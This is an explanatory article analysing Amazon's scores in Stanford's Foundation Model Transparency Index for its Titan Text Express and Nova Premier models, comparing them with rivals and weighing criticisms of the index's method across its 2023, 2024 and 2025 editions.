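Compute hurt Amazon's score more than any other topic. The average developer earned 3.6 of the seven compute points, and Amazon earned none. With all seven, Amazon would have scored 48 and passed Google. Some developers told the researchers that they couldn't report energy use because their computing provider hadn't given them the details. That explanation hardly applies to Amazon, since it is one of the largest such providers.

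The downstream gap is more surprising, because Amazon did better than average on usage policy and model behavior policy. Most of the gap comes from 20 indicators covering distribution, notices to users, data protection, updates, feedback and documentation, on which Amazon earned 12 points and the average developer earned nearly 17. Amazon's report was therefore weaker than its rivals' even on some topics that customers care about, where disclosure helps to sell the product.

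About ten of the 17 points separating Amazon from the average come from information that other developers disclosed only after the researchers approached them. New disclosures added 14.2 points to the average score. Amazon's report marks only five answers as new, and four of those earned a point. Without new disclosures, Amazon would have scored 37 against an average of 43.7.

Even five may be too high, because Amazon's "new" explanation of how its usage and behavior policies work together repeats text from the Bedrock user guide. Amazon gave the same text under another indicator, where its report does not mark it as new.

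### The rise from 12 to 41

Amazon came last of ten developers in the index's first edition, in October 2023, with 12 points. The next lowest, Inflection, had 21. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the paper on that edition, treats Amazon's score as unusually low even though scores were low overall.

Amazon spokesperson Nathan Strauss objected that "it would be premature to gauge the transparency of a foundation model" before general release, according to Axios' *AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows* (2023). Fortune (2023) also noted that Titan Text was still in private preview. The model had no service card at that time.

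Seven months later Amazon had gained 29 points, the third-largest rise after AI21 Labs (50) and the group that includes Hugging Face (32). Bommasani and colleagues break down 18 of Amazon's 29 points by topic:

- three each for the model's basic features, capabilities, risks and usage policy;
- two for training methods;
- one each for data labor, access to the model, distribution and feedback.

The other 11 came from smaller topics, for which the researchers don't give changes by company.

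New disclosures can account for at most four of the 29 points. The rest must come from documents Amazon published around the launch, or from older material the researchers missed or scored more strictly in 2023.

The researchers scored three other developers on the same model both times, which helps to separate these explanations. OpenAI's score for GPT-4 rose by one point, and the only answer that changed contained new information. Meta's score for Llama 2 rose by six points. Knowing their own documents therefore seems to have added little to either company's score.

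AI21 Labs is a less clear case. Its score rose from 25 to 75, according to The Decoder's *AI companies make progress on AI transparency*, but roughly half of the 75 points came from new disclosures. Better reporting of existing material could explain the remaining 12 or so points of the 50-point increase.

If the benefit to Amazon was between zero and a dozen points, its launch documents account for roughly 13 to 25 of the 29. The higher end seems more likely, since many of the gains were on topics that a service card covers. This is only an estimate, because Meta's and OpenAI's models were already well known, and the researchers may have found it harder to search for material on a model in preview.

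Amazon's complaint about timing was largely fair. But general release didn't raise its scores on data and compute, which were zero in both editions. Even before customers used the model, Amazon could have disclosed which chips it was trained on.

### Points Amazon may have left unclaimed

A blank answer scored zero in 2024 even if a public document contained the information. In 2023, the researchers sometimes found material that earned a company a point the company didn't think it deserved. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 method rules this out because it assumes companies know their own documentation best.

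Amazon may have lost a few points this way. The most likely case is the indicator on how it monitors the model's use. Amazon left it blank, but a scorer could reasonably have accepted AWS's automated abuse detection as a monitoring mechanism.

Amazon also didn't get the point for disclosing who owns the hardware used to train Express. It almost certainly used AWS's machines, and could probably have earned the point by saying so in one sentence.

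The case is weaker on steps to protect personal information in the training data. AWS's privacy page is vague about its safeguards, and the page is undated, so it may not have existed when Amazon answered.

All three points together would have raised Amazon to 44, still second from the bottom.

### Criticisms of the Index

*A new Stanford index to assess the transparency of leading AI models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, criticized the index's first edition for weighting every question equally and giving no partial credit. It also warned that companies might focus on raising their scores instead of fixing the gaps that matter most.

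The weighting affects how bad Amazon looks. If the upstream indicators counted double, Amazon would have 33% of the available points against an average of 55%. If they didn't count at all, it would have 56% against 63%. The total is therefore too generous to Amazon for a reader who wants to know what went into the model, though a customer interested only in documentation could reasonably think it harsh.

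Bommasani and colleagues accept much of the worry that developers may game the index. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when people target it. They also found that developers often disclosed only what was easiest within a topic. Their remedies for later editions included splitting up ambiguous indicators and raising the standard for earning a point. Amazon passed up easy points in the 2024 edition, so there is little sign that it gamed the index.

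Another weakness is that developers chose which model the researchers would score. Bommasani and colleagues admit that a company could pick its most transparent model instead of its most important one, and that they can't check whether it did. This probably made little difference to Amazon's score, since its other Titan text model on general release, Lite, came from the same family and had much the same documentation. The choice may have mattered more for the comparison with other developers. Microsoft, for instance, chose Phi-2, a small model whose weights anyone can download, and the top score went to a code-writing model from an open research collaboration.

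The Index also applies the same standard to companies that sell to businesses and companies that serve the public. Several companies asked the researchers to mark some indicators "Not Applicable", but the scoring allowed only yes or no. Some also said they told customers more than they could publish. The researchers reply that they can verify public disclosures, which also reach everyone, though they are open to assessing disclosures to governments and customers as well.

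Amazon could be more transparent than its score suggests if it gives large Bedrock customers details under contract. But selling to businesses didn't stop other companies from scoring well. Bommasani and colleagues name Aleph Alpha alongside Amazon as a company that builds models mainly for businesses, and Aleph Alpha earned 75 points. Writer and IBM, which also sell to businesses, earned 56 and 64.

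The most basic objection to the index concerns the meaning of transparency. Within days of the first edition's release, the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert attacked it in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023). The two lowest scorers of 2024 illustrate the problem. Adept released the weights of its model, Fuyu-8B, so anyone could download it, count its parameters and run tests on it without Adept's permission. Amazon released no weights and withheld even the size of Express, yet it scored eight points more than Adept.

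Releasing a model's weights earns few points directly, because most indicators measure what a developer has documented. This favors a company with a legal department and usage policies. The median score for developers of open models was only 5.5 points higher than for developers of closed models.

The Index measures how much a company discloses in writing, so its total is a poor guide to how far outsiders can examine the model. A researcher who wants to study a model's behavior would learn far more from the weights of Adept's Fuyu-8B than from the disclosures that earned Amazon its eight extra points. Bommasani and colleagues point out that open weights don't tell the public what data a developer used, how much computing the model took or who uses it. Adept earned just one upstream point, two fewer than Amazon.

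### The 2025 edition

Amazon's score fell two points to 39 in the next edition, published in December 2025, for a newer model called Nova Premier. The average was about 41, so Amazon moved from far below average to just below it.

The questions changed between 2024 and 2025, so the lower score doesn't show that Amazon became more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* added indicators on how developers acquire data, how people use the models and how developers monitor them. Some old indicators also became harder. In 2024 Amazon earned five of six points for basic facts about Express, missing only its size. In 2025 a single indicator covered the model's inputs, outputs, components, architecture and size, so a developer that disclosed everything except size would get no credit on it. Amazon, Google and OpenAI all scored zero on model information that year, according to Stanford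 CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Comparing Amazon with the same rivals in both editions is more informative than comparing its two totals. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Amazon trailed all five in 2024, but in 2025 it was ahead of OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, and two points behind Google. Most of this relative improvement came from the others' larger losses. The overall average is a less reliable comparison because the 2025 edition also included developers new to the Index, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

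Amazon disclosed somewhat more about data and compute in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024 it earned one point on the 26 indicators covering data, data labor, data access and compute. In Amazon's 2025 report, published by Stanford CRFM, it earned four points on the first 25 indicators, which cover similar ground under different rules. It earned the four points for disclosing its methods of acquiring data, the purpose of its synthetic data, its data processing methods, and its computing provider, AWS.

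The answers contain several facts that Amazon had not given for Titan:

- Amazon acquires data by licensing, crawling, generating it with models, and having people create or label it.
- It has an agreement with the *New York Times* that allows it to train its models on the newspaper's content. The report gave no point for this, because Amazon did not say whether it had other licensed sources.
- The training data covers more than 200 languages, with particular emphasis on 15 of them.
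- Amazon filters the data, removes duplicates and adds metadata. Filtering includes removing or de-identifying some personal data "when feasible".
- It trained the Nova models on its own Trainium1 chips and on Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips.

Amazon's promises about customer data in Bedrock don't cover its own Nova website, where it keeps people's interactions and may use them to improve its services, including its AI models.

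Amazon refused to answer many of the other questions. It said it does not publish the name of its web crawler, how website owners can opt out, what it pays for licensed data, or how it pays and protects data workers. It also declined to give the size of the training data and the training time. These refusals earned no points, but they are more informative than the blanks of 2024 because they show that Amazon considered the questions and chose not to answer.
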